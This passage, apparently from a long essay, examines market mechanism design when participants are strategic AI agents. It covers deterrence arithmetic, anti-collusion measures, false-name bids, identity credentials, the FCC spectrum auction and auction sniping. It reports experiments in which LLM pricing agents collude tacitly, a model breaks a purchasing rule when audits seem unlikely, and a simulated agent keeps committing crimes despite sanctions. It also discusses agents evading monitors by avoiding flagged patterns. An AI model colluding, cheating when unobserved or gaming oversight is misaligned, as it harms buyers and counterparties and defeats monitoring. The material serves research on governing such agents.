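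Mistakes about how traders reason can lose just as much. Crawford calculated how the double auction performs with level-1 traders, who treat the other side's price as random. They demand too much, so they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, and the gains fall from 9/64 in equilibrium to 1/24, a quarter of the full gains. Level-2 traders expect these high demands, so they demand less than in equilibrium and achieve 11/72, or 92% of the full gains. The posted price yields 75% in both cases. If every pair of traders either plays the equilibrium or is level-1, the posted price yields more on average once the chance of a level-1 pair exceeds about 16%.

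Asking traders for honest reports instead of prices solves this problem when the odds are even, because honesty is then the best reply at level 1 and above. But Crawford proves that for almost all other odds, a designer who can't observe the traders' levels and wants all of them to be honest has to use a posted price. In this case, uncertainty about how people think leads to the same rule as requiring dominant strategies.

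### Whether stronger participants change the balance

AI participants may be less prone to level-1 mistakes. Two equally capable systems that each know the odds and how the other will play could reach the equilibrium of the double auction and collect the extra 1/64 that a posted price gives up. In such a market, better participants make Bayesian design more reliable.

Suppose instead that the traders have unequal ability. Ana can forecast Ben's bid perfectly, and she asks exactly that amount whenever it exceeds her cost. If Ben doesn't know this, he makes his equilibrium bid and stays out when his value is below 1/4. If he does know, his bid is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and his best offer is half his value.

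| | Ana's expected gain | Ben's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction, no forecasts | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |
| Ana forecasts, Ben is unaware | 0.102 | 0.055 | 0.156 |
| Ana forecasts, Ben knows | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

Ana's skill raises the total at first, because she no longer loses sales by asking too much, but it leaves Ben worse off. Once Ben knows about her skill, the total falls to what the posted price would have produced, and Ana earns less than she would have without the skill. She therefore has good reason to hide it, and a designer who sees only the bids may not know which row of the table applies.

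Forecasting also costs money. The secret forecast is worth 1/32 to Ana, twice the double auction's advantage over the posted price. If she spends that much on computing to get it, the net total is again 1/8. Carroll has studied a planner who counts such costs. Strategy-proof rules make this spending pointless, and in a simplified version of his trading model they have the best guarantee for some parameters. For others, letting one side name a take-it-or-leave-it price is better.

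The double auction has many other equilibria, and a capable trader may be able to influence which one people expect. If everyone comes to believe that bicycles sell at 2/3 or not at all, no trader can gain by naming a different price. Ana's expected gain then rises from 0.070 to 0.074, while Ben's falls to 0.037 and the total falls to 0.111.

Robustness therefore becomes more valuable as participants get stronger, especially when their abilities are unequal or hidden. But stronger participants also make it more harmful to protect the wrong part of the mechanism. Under a posted price, Ana can't gain by forecasting Ben's decision, but she would still prefer a price of 2/3 to one of 1/2. If she can bribe whoever sets the price, or supply misleading sales data, she gets the same 0.074 and Ben the same 0.037, even though accepting or refusing honestly remains a dominant strategy for both. The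 designer has then given up the extra gains from the double auction without stopping Ana from manipulating the price. Batching trades to protect against fast rivals, adding noise for privacy and ruling out false-name bids all reduce efficiency too, so the designer has to judge which threats are likely before deciding how much trade to give up.

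## The case for monitoring and enforcement around the mechanism

A designer who has to judge which threats are likely will sometimes be wrong. Supporters of enforcement think no rulebook can be complete, so a market needs people who watch participants and can fine, sue or expel them, or cancel a sale. If Ana uses a malformed message to get Ben's bid dropped, the seller can void the result, rerun the auction and make Ana pay for the disruption, even without having foreseen the trick.

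### The arithmetic of deterrence

In practice, Hurwicz's test for successful enforcement means comparing the gain from cheating with the expected penalty. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, trace the comparison to the economist Gary Becker, who formalised it in 1968. If *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty, cheating doesn't pay when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

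Suppose a trick gains 100 and the chance of detection is 10%. The penalty must then exceed 1,000 to deter it. If the seller also voids the sale whenever she detects the trick, the cheat keeps the 100 only nine times in ten, so a penalty above 900 is enough. Voiding the sale helps the victims, but it adds little deterrence when detection is rare.

Now suppose the cheat is an AI agent with assets of 200. It can't lose more than 200, however large the fine, so its expected loss is at most 20 and the trick is still worth trying. To deter it by fines alone, the seller would have to detect the trick more than half the time. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this as the standard argument for compulsory insurance, because an insurer that prices risk correctly charges for expected losses in advance through premiums. The law can also require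 participants to hold a minimum amount of assets.

Another remedy is a deposit. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares collateral behind AI agents to the performance bonds that builders post and the margin that traders put up. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider makes a promise and deposits money behind it. For example, the provider might promise that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. Software records what the assistant does. A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim, and a verifier checks the record against the promise and settles the claim from the deposit. The deposit ensures that there is money to pay a penalty, but someone has to write the promise in advance as a test on the record, so the scheme covers only misconduct that someone anticipated. A deposit of 1,000 against a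 gain of 100 would also keep out small participants.

A superhuman strategist may also be harder to catch. If its skill cuts the chance of detection from 10% to 1%, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Unlike strategy-proofness, deterrence depends on how skilled the strategist is relative to the people monitoring it.

### Five ways to fight collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the methods people have used against cartels into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents.

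| Approach | Example among people | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for a price cartel | Lower the agent's reward, take away tools, suspend or expel it |
| Leniency | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity for the first agent to report, bounties for agents that detect collusion |
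| Monitoring | Regulators screen electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Logs of messages and actions, overseer programs, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids, fewer public price announcements | One-shot interactions, delayed feedback, more varied participants |
| Governance | Independent observers attend bid evaluations | Separate the developers from those who set sanctions, keep a human-operated shutdown |

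Market design, the subject of all the theorems so far, is only one of the five. Leniency is the most similar to it, since it tries to make betraying the cartel each member's best strategy. In one proposal that Idowu and colleagues describe, a platform promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then cut theirs in retaliation. If the sellers believe the promise, each wants to be first, so prices fall at once and the platform never has to pay.

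Two problems affect nearly all of these methods. The first is that investigators can't easily trace an AI system's behaviour to particular weights or training episodes, whereas they can often trace a human cartel to particular people and meetings. Nor can they easily show whether the system meant to coordinate or stumbled into a profitable pattern. A fine may therefore punish the company that deployed the system for conduct it never chose. The second problem is that developers can easily copy, alter or restart an agent, and there is no agreement on how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. A ban or a bad reputation may therefore not carry over to the new version. Sanctions would have to apply to the person or firm behind the agent, and the market operator would have to know who that is.

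### Whether penalties change what AI agents do

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three interventions on a market with two sellers, both run by the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. Each seller set a price in each of 300 rounds and saw past prices and its own sales and profits, but could not send messages. Each unit cost 1 to make. When both sellers charged 1.473, neither could gain by changing its own price alone. Their joint profit was highest when both charged 1.925. Garra's collusion index is 0 at the first price and 1 at the second.

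The first intervention was a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. The second imitated damages claims. In every round, the software multiplied each seller's accumulated overcharges by a detection probability that rose with prices, then deducted the result from the seller's profit. The sellers saw only the profit after this deduction. The third added another seller that picked random prices around 1.47.

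These are the results over the last 50 rounds, with a prompt that told the models to avoid anything that would undermine profitability:

| Intervention | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 |

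The entrant's index uses a lower competitive price, about 1.38, because a third seller makes the market more competitive. With a second prompt, which reminded the models that lower prices usually increase sales volume, the index was already −0.166 without any intervention.

Garra calls the results exploratory, since they come from one model and seven runs for each combination of prompt and intervention. The most effective intervention was not a penalty, and the damages were much more reliable than any court's. The software charged the expected amount every round, with no delay, no luck and no bankrupt defendants, and it could calculate the competitive price exactly because the experimenter had written the demand formula.

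In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between the effects of warnings and penalties. Two AI firms chose how much of two goods to produce and could collude by each specialising in one good. Across six pairings of models, with 90 runs per condition, a written ban on collusion did not reliably reduce it. A program that watched public market data and imposed warnings, escalating fines and suspensions cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%. But the program penalised the same patterns of specialisation and concentration that the study used to measure collusion, so the results show that the firms learned to avoid those patterns, but not whether they coordinated in some other way.

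Penalties failed in other experiments. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten agents, all using a Grok model, who could steal from, threaten or punch each other and set fire to buildings. When victims and witnesses could report crimes from anywhere and the town sanctioned proven offenders, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. This fits Becker's condition that a penalty deters only someone who minds it. When the software blocked the harmful actions, no agent committed a crime in any of 18 runs, but the software could do this only because its designers had a list of harmful actions.

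Weak penalties can even reduce compliance. Okamoto and Erol's team had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant, under a rule that suppliers must hold an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when the prompt mentioned no penalty. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34% of the time. When the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it always obeyed.

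Gemini's choices match the inequality. A fine equal to the gain can't deter unless detection is certain, while a fine of three times the gain deters once the chance of detection passes one third. Five of the other models obeyed every time even with the small fine, so they apparently followed the rule for some reason other than calculation. A designer can't count on that from a superhuman strategist looking for profit, so the expected fine has to exceed the gain.

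### An auction that relies on a detector

Regulators usually act after a sale, but an auction designer could use suspected collusion to decide how to sell in the first place. *Robust Decision Making and Mechanism Design for Algorithmic Markets and Platforms*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, introduces an auction that does this with a "collusion detection oracle". Kudva and Aswani (2025) develop the idea in detail in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information*.

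In an example adapted from theirs, a seller has three identical prints. Five bidders each want one, and they value it at 103, 102, 101, 70 and 1. In the natural extension of the second-price auction, the three highest bidders win and each pays the highest losing bid. If everyone bids their true value, the price is 70 and the seller receives 210. But if the bidders with values of 103 and 101 work together, the one with the value of 101 can bid 0. The price then falls to 1, the seller receives 3, and the pair's joint gain rises from 64 to 102.

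A take-it-or-leave-it price would prevent this, since no bid can lower it, but the seller may not know what price to set. The Berkeley auction gets a price from the bidders the detector hasn't flagged. If the detector correctly flags the pair, the seller auctions one print among the other three bidders, and the bidder with a value of 102 wins it for 70. The seller then offers the last two prints to the flagged pair at 70 each. Both accept, and she receives 210 again.

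Suppose the detector misses the bidder with a value of 101, and the seller auctions two prints among the four bidders she trusts. If he bids 0, the price in that group drops to 1 and his partner can buy the last print for 1 as well, so missing one colluder brings back the whole loss. In the full design, the software chooses how many prints to sell to each group and can set a higher price, so the loss may be smaller.

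Honesty is a dominant strategy for every bidder, including the colluders, if the detector is perfect, but only for the bidders who aren't colluding if it is imperfect. Kudva and Aswani also prove a lower bound on how well the auction allocates the items, assuming that the seller knows the distribution of values and the colluders follow a particular bidding plan. False accusations lower this bound more than missed colluders do, because an honest bidder whom the detector flags can buy only after the trusted group has bought, when there may be nothing left.

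In their simulations, even a poor detector helped. They ran auctions with 110 bidders, ten items and anywhere from 10% to 90% of bidders colluding, and measured total welfare, revenue and the welfare of honest bidders as percentages of what an auction without collusion would achieve. When values were spread evenly, a detector that flagged bidders by coin toss kept all three measures at 80% or more. The lowest figure was 49% for the ordinary auction and 24% for a posted price. When values were spread less evenly, the coin-toss version fell to 57%, which was still better than the others.

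None of the detectors in these simulations used bids. The one with the most information used firm size, which a bidder can't change by bidding differently. If a detector learned from bids, participants would have a reason to consider how their bids affect it, and honesty might stop being the best strategy even for those with nothing to hide.

### What enforcement costs honest participants

False accusations weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. If the monitor wrongly fines an honest participant with probability *q*, honesty carries an expected cost too, and the condition becomes

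(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*.

If cheating gains a participant 100, and 10% of cheats are caught, the fine has to exceed 1,000 to deter cheating. If 2% of honest participants are also falsely accused, it has to exceed 1,250. An honest participant then expects to lose 25 in mistaken fines, so anyone who hoped to gain less than that will stay away. In a market of 10,000 where one participant in a hundred cheats, 10 cheats and 198 honest participants will be fined. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their detector to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some early collusion, which lowers the detection rate *p* and so requires larger fines.

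The enforcer may also be dishonest. A seller who could invent a rival bid in a second-price auction could also invent an offence. In another of their experiments, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and programmed the one that ran the platform to cheat. It upheld all 55 of its own false accusations and rejected all 42 complaints about its agents' crimes. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, none of the 55 accusations succeeded. Two of the researchers designed the record-keeping protocol, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

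Monitoring is also difficult because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, AI agents may interact millions of times a day, far too often for people to review, while a fully automated overseer can have blind spots. Sales also become harder to cancel as time passes. If Ana has resold the painting, the seller can undo the original sale only by taking the painting from a buyer who did nothing wrong. And once participants learn which patterns attract attention, the absence of those patterns is no longer good evidence of honesty. Random audits help because nobody can predict them, but an auditor still has to recognise misconduct.

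### Open-ended rules

The remaining choice is whether to define offences by a list of forbidden acts or by a broad ban on manipulation. A list lets honest participants know what is forbidden, but it leaves out whatever its drafters didn't think of. In a 1971 case quoted in *Energy Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2010), an American appeals court said that "the methods and techniques of manipulation are limited only by the ingenuity of man." If that was true of human traders, a list is an even weaker defence against a superhuman strategist.

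In 2001 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale gas and electricity markets, proposed a ban on "anticompetitive behavior" and the "exercise of market power". Many respondents objected that this was vague and would create uncertainty in the market, and FERC produced a more specific version. FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* (2006) then implemented a new law against any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance". A federal court later largely endorsed FERC's broad and flexible idea of fraud, according to the law firm Akin Gump's commentary *Federal Court Upholds FERC’s Expansive Use of Anti-Market Manipulation Rule*.

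Even so, the ban has gaps. *Regulating Electricity Market Manipulation*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that traders can manipulate electricity markets without deceiving anyone. Pirrong says the same of commodities, where a trader with a large enough position can force up a price without making a false statement. He thinks the imprecise American rules let real manipulators escape while exposing aggressive but innocent traders to years of expensive litigation. He wants narrower definitions based on economics.

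Courts have traditionally protected honest traders by requiring proof of intent. An article from the law firm Clifford Chance defends this requirement as a way to stop innocent trading from looking like manipulation in hindsight. The requirement is difficult to apply to AI participants because it is hard to establish what an AI agent intended. Without it, however, any unusual and profitable strategy could be treated as manipulation, including a better way to value the goods, and punishing such strategies would deprive the market of some of the benefit of clever participants.

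Supporters of discretion can reply that every other defence depends on foresight. The proof covers only the bids in the model, the deposit covers only the promises in the contract, and the software blocks only the actions on its list. A judge or regulator with broad powers can punish cheating that nobody had imagined. This advantage protects statutes from most of the loopholes Schneier describes, but it helps only after somebody notices the conduct. Garra's damages rule avoids some of this problem by charging for high prices, whatever produced them. However, it requires a good estimate of the competitive price, and in a new market nobody may have one.

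The mechanism can make enforcement easier. If a better auction format cuts a trick's gain from 100 to 15, then at a 10% chance of detection a fine just above 150 is enough to deter it, and the agent with assets of 200 can pay that fine.

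## Whether participants can be told apart

Fines depend on knowing who is behind each bid, and so does the guarantee that honest bidding is dominant. Its proof assumes that the list of bidders is fixed and that each name on it is a separate participant with separate interests. Ben can add to the list by bidding under a second name, and a company that owns several of the goods in a market may openly appear on it several times.

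Ben gains nothing by bidding under a second name in the painting auction, because an extra bid from him can only raise the price he pays. Few other rules protect as well against extra names. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) considers rules for a single item that always award it, treat bidders alike, charge nothing to a bidder who values the item at nothing, and make honest bidding the best strategy whatever others bid. It proves that, of these rules, only the second-price auction also gives nobody a reason to add a name. If the seller instead picked the winner at random from everyone willing to pay 5, Ben could raise his chance against Ana from a half to two thirds by entering twice.

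### One bidder under two names

With several items, even the natural extension of the second-price auction, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, fails when a bidder can use more than one name. Bidders state what each package of items is worth to them, and the seller chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner pays the amount by which her presence reduces the total stated value of what everyone else receives. With one painting, that amount is the second-highest bid. Bidding honestly is a dominant strategy as long as every bidder uses one name.

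Suppose the seller offers two panels, A and B. Ana values the pair at 10 and a single panel at nothing. Ben values each panel at 4 and the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, Ana wins the pair and pays 8, which is what it would have been worth to Ben if she hadn't taken part.

Ben now registers as two bidders, bidding 9 for panel A under one name and 9 for panel B under the other. The combined 18 beats Ana's 10. Without the first name, Ana would get the pair, worth 10. With it, the others get 9, the stated value for panel B under the second name. Ben therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1 under the first name, and the same under the second. He gets the pair for 2 and gains 6. The seller's revenue falls from 8 to 2, and efficiency falls to 80%. If Ben had bid 10 under each name, he would have paid nothing.

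The attack can also go wrong. If Cleo bids 8.5 for panel A alone, Ben pays 8.5 under one name and 1 under the other, and he loses 1.5. His best plan now depends on what the others will bid, so a superhuman forecaster regains the advantage it lost in the second-price auction.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) call these false-name bids in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*. Computer scientists also call them Sybil attacks. Yokoo and his co-authors point out that they are easier to arrange than collusion, since another email address is easy to get. Leniency can't stop them, because Ben is behind both names and has no partner to betray.

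### No efficient auction is safe

Yokoo and his co-authors also proved that changing the payments can't solve the problem. No auction for packages can always be efficient and also make it dominant to bid honestly under one name. Their argument works with the numbers in Ben's attack:

1. Suppose that Ana wants the pair at 10, Ben wants only panel A at 9, and Cleo wants only panel B at 9. An efficient auction gives the panels to Ben and Cleo. Ben would still have won with any bid above 1, so if honesty is dominant, he can't pay more than 1. The same goes for Cleo.
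2. Suppose that Cleo stays home and Ben values each panel at 9 and the pair at 18. He could recreate the first case with two names and pay 2 in total. If he is to have no reason to do so, the auction can't charge him more than 2 under his own name.
3. Suppose that Ben values each panel at only 4. An efficient auction gives the pair to Ana. But Ben can claim to value it at 18, get it for at most 2 and gain at least 6, so honesty isn't dominant after all.

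The theorem assumes that bidders know their own values, may value packages in any way, can stay out without paying, and can use names that the seller can't trace to them. It does not require the auction to treat all names alike.

VCG is safe if the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder stop wanting another. Identical items satisfy this if each extra one is worth no more than the last. The panels are not substitutes for Ana, because one is worthless to her without its partner.

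Where the condition fails, a designer can still rule out false names by giving up efficiency. The simplest way is to sell everything as one lot in a second-price auction. In the first case above, Ana would win the pair at 10 although Ben and Cleo value the separate panels at a total of 18, so efficiency would be 56%. With *m* items, this method guarantees only 1/*m* of the possible value. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) prove in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* that no false-name-proof auction can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1), which is 67% for two items and 20% for nine. Their proof covers auctions that use no randomness, treat items alike, and let a bidder who wins everything still do so if the seller adds an item that only she wants.

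Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, conclude that a seller who cares about efficiency should keep VCG and tolerate false names. Their guarantee depends on how much more an item can be worth to a bidder who already holds others. If holding others can at most double its value, VCG achieves at least a third of the possible value in equilibrium, however many items there are. Existing false-name-proof auctions can fall to 1/*m* of the possible value, where *m* is the number of items, even when the items are substitutes. But the guarantee doesn't cover Ana, who values one panel at nothing and two at 10. It also assumes bidders reach an equilibrium, and it doesn't protect revenue, which Ben's attack cut by three quarters.

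Newer work finds safe rules in narrower settings. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) proves that in one family of auctions for bidders with limited budgets, a bidder does at least as well by taking part honestly under one name as by splitting into several names that trade in the same direction. For markets in which people exchange packages, *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) shows that a trader's gain from false names is at most proportional to how far those names shift the overall mix of reports, provided that small price changes have only limited effects on people's welfare. Someone using ten false names among 10,000 traders would then gain little. But someone who could easily create another 10,000 names could shift the mix a great deal, so the bound is useful only if something else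 limits the number of names.

### The US broadcast incentive auction

The same assumption caused a problem in a real auction, even though nobody needed a false name. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted to move radio spectrum from television to mobile phones, so it bought licences from television stations, packed the remaining stations into fewer channels and sold the freed spectrum to phone companies. When the auction closed in March 2017, phone companies had bid $19.6 billion and stations were due $10.1 billion.

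The FCC made each station an offer that started high and fell each round. Offers were larger for stations with a higher broadcast volume, a score that combined how many viewers a station reached with how many other stations it interfered with. A station could refuse at any point and stay on the air. If the FCC could then no longer find a channel for another station, it bought that other station at the price it was currently offering for it.

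The dominant strategy for an owner with one station was to keep accepting until the offer fell to the station's value as a business. The theory behind the design assumed that every bidder had only one thing to sell. But *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) found that 124 of 202 local markets had at least one owner with several stations.

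In their example of what such an owner can do, there are three stations but room for only one to stay on the air. All three have the same broadcast volume, and offers start at 900. Suppose Ana owns two of the stations and Ben owns the third.

| Station | Worth as a business | If all are honest | If Ana withholds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's first | 100 | Sells for 500 | Sells for 900 |
| Ana's second | 300 | Sells for 500 | Stays on the air |
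| Ben's | 500 | Stays on the air | Sells for 900 |

If both owners are honest, Ben refuses when the offer reaches 500 and takes the only channel. The FCC then has to buy Ana's two stations at 500 each, and she gains 400 + 200 = 600. If she instead withdraws her second station at the start, it takes the channel, and the FCC has to buy the other two stations at 900 each. Ana gains 800, Ben gains 400, and the FCC pays 1,800 instead of 1,000. A separate owner of the second station would never do this, because she would give up a gain of 200 and get nothing in return.

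Private equity firms began buying stations well before the auction. Between 2011 and 2015, LocusPoint Networks, NRJ TV and OTA Broadcasting bought 48 of them for at least $380 million. They gave up 19 in the auction and sold another 26 soon afterwards, mostly for less than they had paid. Overall, OTA made a return of at least 509% and NRJ at least 200%, while LocusPoint appears to have lost money. *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, argues that this looks much more like withholding than like ordinary speculation.

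The sales figures are weaker evidence than that suggests, because in the researchers' own simulation the three firms sold about 19 stations whether owners were honest or withheld some. The firms' choice of stations is stronger evidence, since they owned 13 of the 20 stations that most often proved essential to raising prices in the simulation. But a speculator who meant to bid honestly would also have wanted stations that were hard to fit into the remaining channels.

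The simulation estimates the potential rather than the actual cost of withholding stations. Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the value of 1,670 stations from advertising revenue, industry accounts and past sales, and drew 100 sets of plausible values. For each set, they ran a simplified version of the auction with honest bidding. They then let owners with several stations in a local market withhold some of them, and searched for every combination of choices in which no owner would gain by changing only its own choices.

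| Spectrum to clear | Payouts if honest | Payouts with withholding | Rise | Rise under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 MHz | $2.48 billion | $2.81 billion | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| 126 MHz | $15.77 billion | $22.46 billion | 42.4% | 4.6% |

The FCC started with a target of 126 MHz and gave it up when stations demanded $86.4 billion and phone companies offered $23.1 billion, so only the 13.5% figure relates to the amount of spectrum it bought. Even for that amount, the model predicts payouts far below the actual $10.1 billion, partly because it assumes that every eligible station took part, when only about half did. With the actual participants, predicted payouts rise to $4.76 billion, and withholding adds 9.8%. The model also mostly leaves out owners who withhold a station in one city to raise prices in a neighboring one, so it may understate the effect of withholding.

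For a given target, the simulated harm is mostly a transfer from taxpayers to station owners, including those with only one station. At the lower target, owners needed to withhold only about 29 stations on average to cause it. Finding the right ones is the hard part, and the simulations for that target took 23,710 days of processor time. A superhuman strategist that found a shortcut would know which stations to buy years before the auction.

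Under the proposed rule, an owner that withholds a station must also withhold all its other stations with a higher broadcast volume, so it could no longer hold back a minor station to raise the price of a major one. In the simulation, the rule removes 71% of the rise at the lower target and 89% at the higher one. The researchers are unsure whether the rule would survive a legal challenge.

### What AI agents change

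The television auction had a limited number of stations, each with an owner on record. AI agents are much easier to multiply. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a public registry where agents on three blockchains can list themselves and rate one another. The registry launched in January 2026 and held more than 170,000 agents by mid-May, but only 3% to 15% on each blockchain had a valid listing and at least one working service. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as false identities that appeared to be coordinated. Faking or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. An auction that accepted the same identities would have the same weakness, although the study examined ratings rather than bids.

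A designer can also make the opposite mistake and treat several owners as one. On Ethereum, one of the three blockchains, 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents, partly because some platforms register agents on behalf of their users. Counting wallets would therefore merge people with separate interests. Counting models would not work either, because Ana and Ben may both hire agents that run on the same company's model, and Ben can run his two false bidders on different models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds that no current standard lets anyone count AI agents as distinct entities, and lists model fingerprints as one possible way to do it. But an auction's payment rule depends on who gets the goods and the money, which a fingerprint would not identify. Copies of one model might cooperate on behalf of different owners, but that is a separate problem, closer to a side deal.

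### Credentials, identifiers, deposits and fees

The best-developed way to limit how many names a person can use is the personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, *Personhood credentials*, 2024). Each issuer gives a person at most one. The holder has a fixed pseudonym on each website, which nobody can link to her pseudonyms elsewhere. AI systems can't get credentials for themselves if issuers require people to appear in person or show a physical document. An auction that accepted one bidder per credential from a single issuer would stop Ben from inventing a second bidder.

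It would not stop Ben from borrowing someone else's credential. A second name is worth up to 8 to him in the auction of the two panels, so he could pay Cleo 3 to use hers and still gain up to 5. Adler and colleagues recognise that people may transfer credentials, and suggest asking holders to prove themselves again from time to time. That would catch a thief, but Cleo could cooperate with Ben and pass the check for him. If the auction accepted credentials from several issuers, Ben could also get one from each. A company with 500 employees might be able to field 500 bidders, each with a genuine credential.

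An identifier for the agent itself doesn't limit how many identities its owner can hold. It can show that an agent is the same one that traded yesterday, but the owner can register another agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, lists as a threat a swarm of agents whose identities are all individually valid.

Tying each agent to its owner works better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines one root credential per person with a public link from each agent to the person behind it, so that others can see when several agents share an owner. The auction can then price Ben's two bids of 9 together. Without Ben, Ana would have won the pair, which she values at 10, so he would have to pay 10 for something he values at 8. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) links agents to a verified legal entity, which adds a real cost to each identity and gives others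 somebody to hold responsible. But one person can own several companies, so this stops false names only if the check identifies whoever controls each company. Neither scheme detects a person who willingly lets someone else run agents under their name.

A refundable deposit does little to stop a rich owner from using several names. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a deposit of 100 held for a week costs Ben about 0.10 per name. He loses the deposit only if the seller discovers that the names are his.

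An entry fee is a stronger deterrent because Ben pays it for every name and never gets it back. The best version of his attack gains 8 and uses two names, so a fee above 4 makes it unprofitable. But Ana gains only 2 when Ben bids honestly, so she would lose money by entering. If the seller charged only for extra names, Ana wouldn't have to pay, but the seller would have to know which names were extra.

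Fees are especially hard to set when trades are tiny. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected data on 66 million payments by AI agents. The median was one cent, so a one-cent fee would double the cost of a typical purchase. Their system for rating sellers weights each customer's choices by how much that customer has spent with providers the buyer already uses, rather than counting names. A false customer therefore has to spend real money with those providers to gain influence. In simulated attacks, manipulating a rating cost 20% of what the targeted buyer had spent, compared with 0.9% under a standard method that counts similar customers. The protection assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing providers.

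None of these measures would have prevented withholding in the television auction, because the FCC could already find out who owned each station. It needed a rule about what a known owner may do with several stations. Such a rule depends on accurate ownership records. An owner who could place each station with an apparently unrelated agent could still withhold one and sell the rest.

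## Whether speed races can be designed away

In the painting auction, the seller opens all the envelopes together, so it doesn't matter whether Ben seals his bid on Monday or a second before the deadline. Economists call this kind of model static because it treats everyone's actions as simultaneous. On a real auction site or stock exchange, bids arrive one at a time and participants choose when to send them. A static model of these markets therefore omits timing as a channel, even if everybody is who they claim to be.

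### Late bids on eBay

Around 2000, eBay and Amazon both ran auctions that came close to the second-price format. A bidder entered a maximum, and the site's software raised her bid just enough to stay ahead of the next-highest maximum. eBay auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon auctions ended only after ten minutes without a bid.

eBay advised people to enter their true maximum early. That would be good advice if nobody could respond to it, but on eBay other bidders could watch the price and bid again. Suppose Ana values the painting at 10 but doesn't understand the format. She bids 2, and raises her bid only when somebody passes her. If Ben enters 8 at the start, Ana keeps raising her bid until she passes him, and he gets nothing. If he enters 8 in the last few seconds, she has no time to reply, and he gets the painting for just over 2. He gains almost 6, and efficiency falls to 80%.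 Waiting also protects him from a dishonest seller who would bid against him under another name.

A late bid may not arrive in time. The website esnipe.com, which placed last-second bids for its customers, reported that 4.5% of those bids failed in September 2000. Even with that risk, Ben expects to gain about 5.7.

Bidders who understand the format perfectly may wait too. Suppose Ana and Ben both value the painting at 10. If they bid early, they push the price up to 10 and neither gains anything. If both wait until the last second, each has about a 4.3% chance of being the only one whose bid arrives, and so getting the painting for almost nothing. Waiting is worth about 0.43 to each of them. Neither wants to bid early, because the other would have time to respond. Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, describe this as a kind of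 implicit collusion against the seller.

They compared 480 auctions of computers and antiques from October 1999 to January 2000, half from each site. Bids in the closing seconds were much more common on eBay. Experienced bidders bid later than beginners on eBay but earlier than beginners on Amazon, where only 28 of the 240 auctions ran past their scheduled end. The sites also differed in other ways, such as eBay's far larger size, but *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) reports controlled experiments in which the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference. Amazon's ending rule had removed most of the reward for late bidding.

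### How public news starts a race

A stock exchange can't wait for ten quiet minutes, because trading in a popular share never stops for that long. Most exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this practice is a design flaw, because it makes latency arbitrage profitable even when everyone learns the news at the same moment. A race goes like this:

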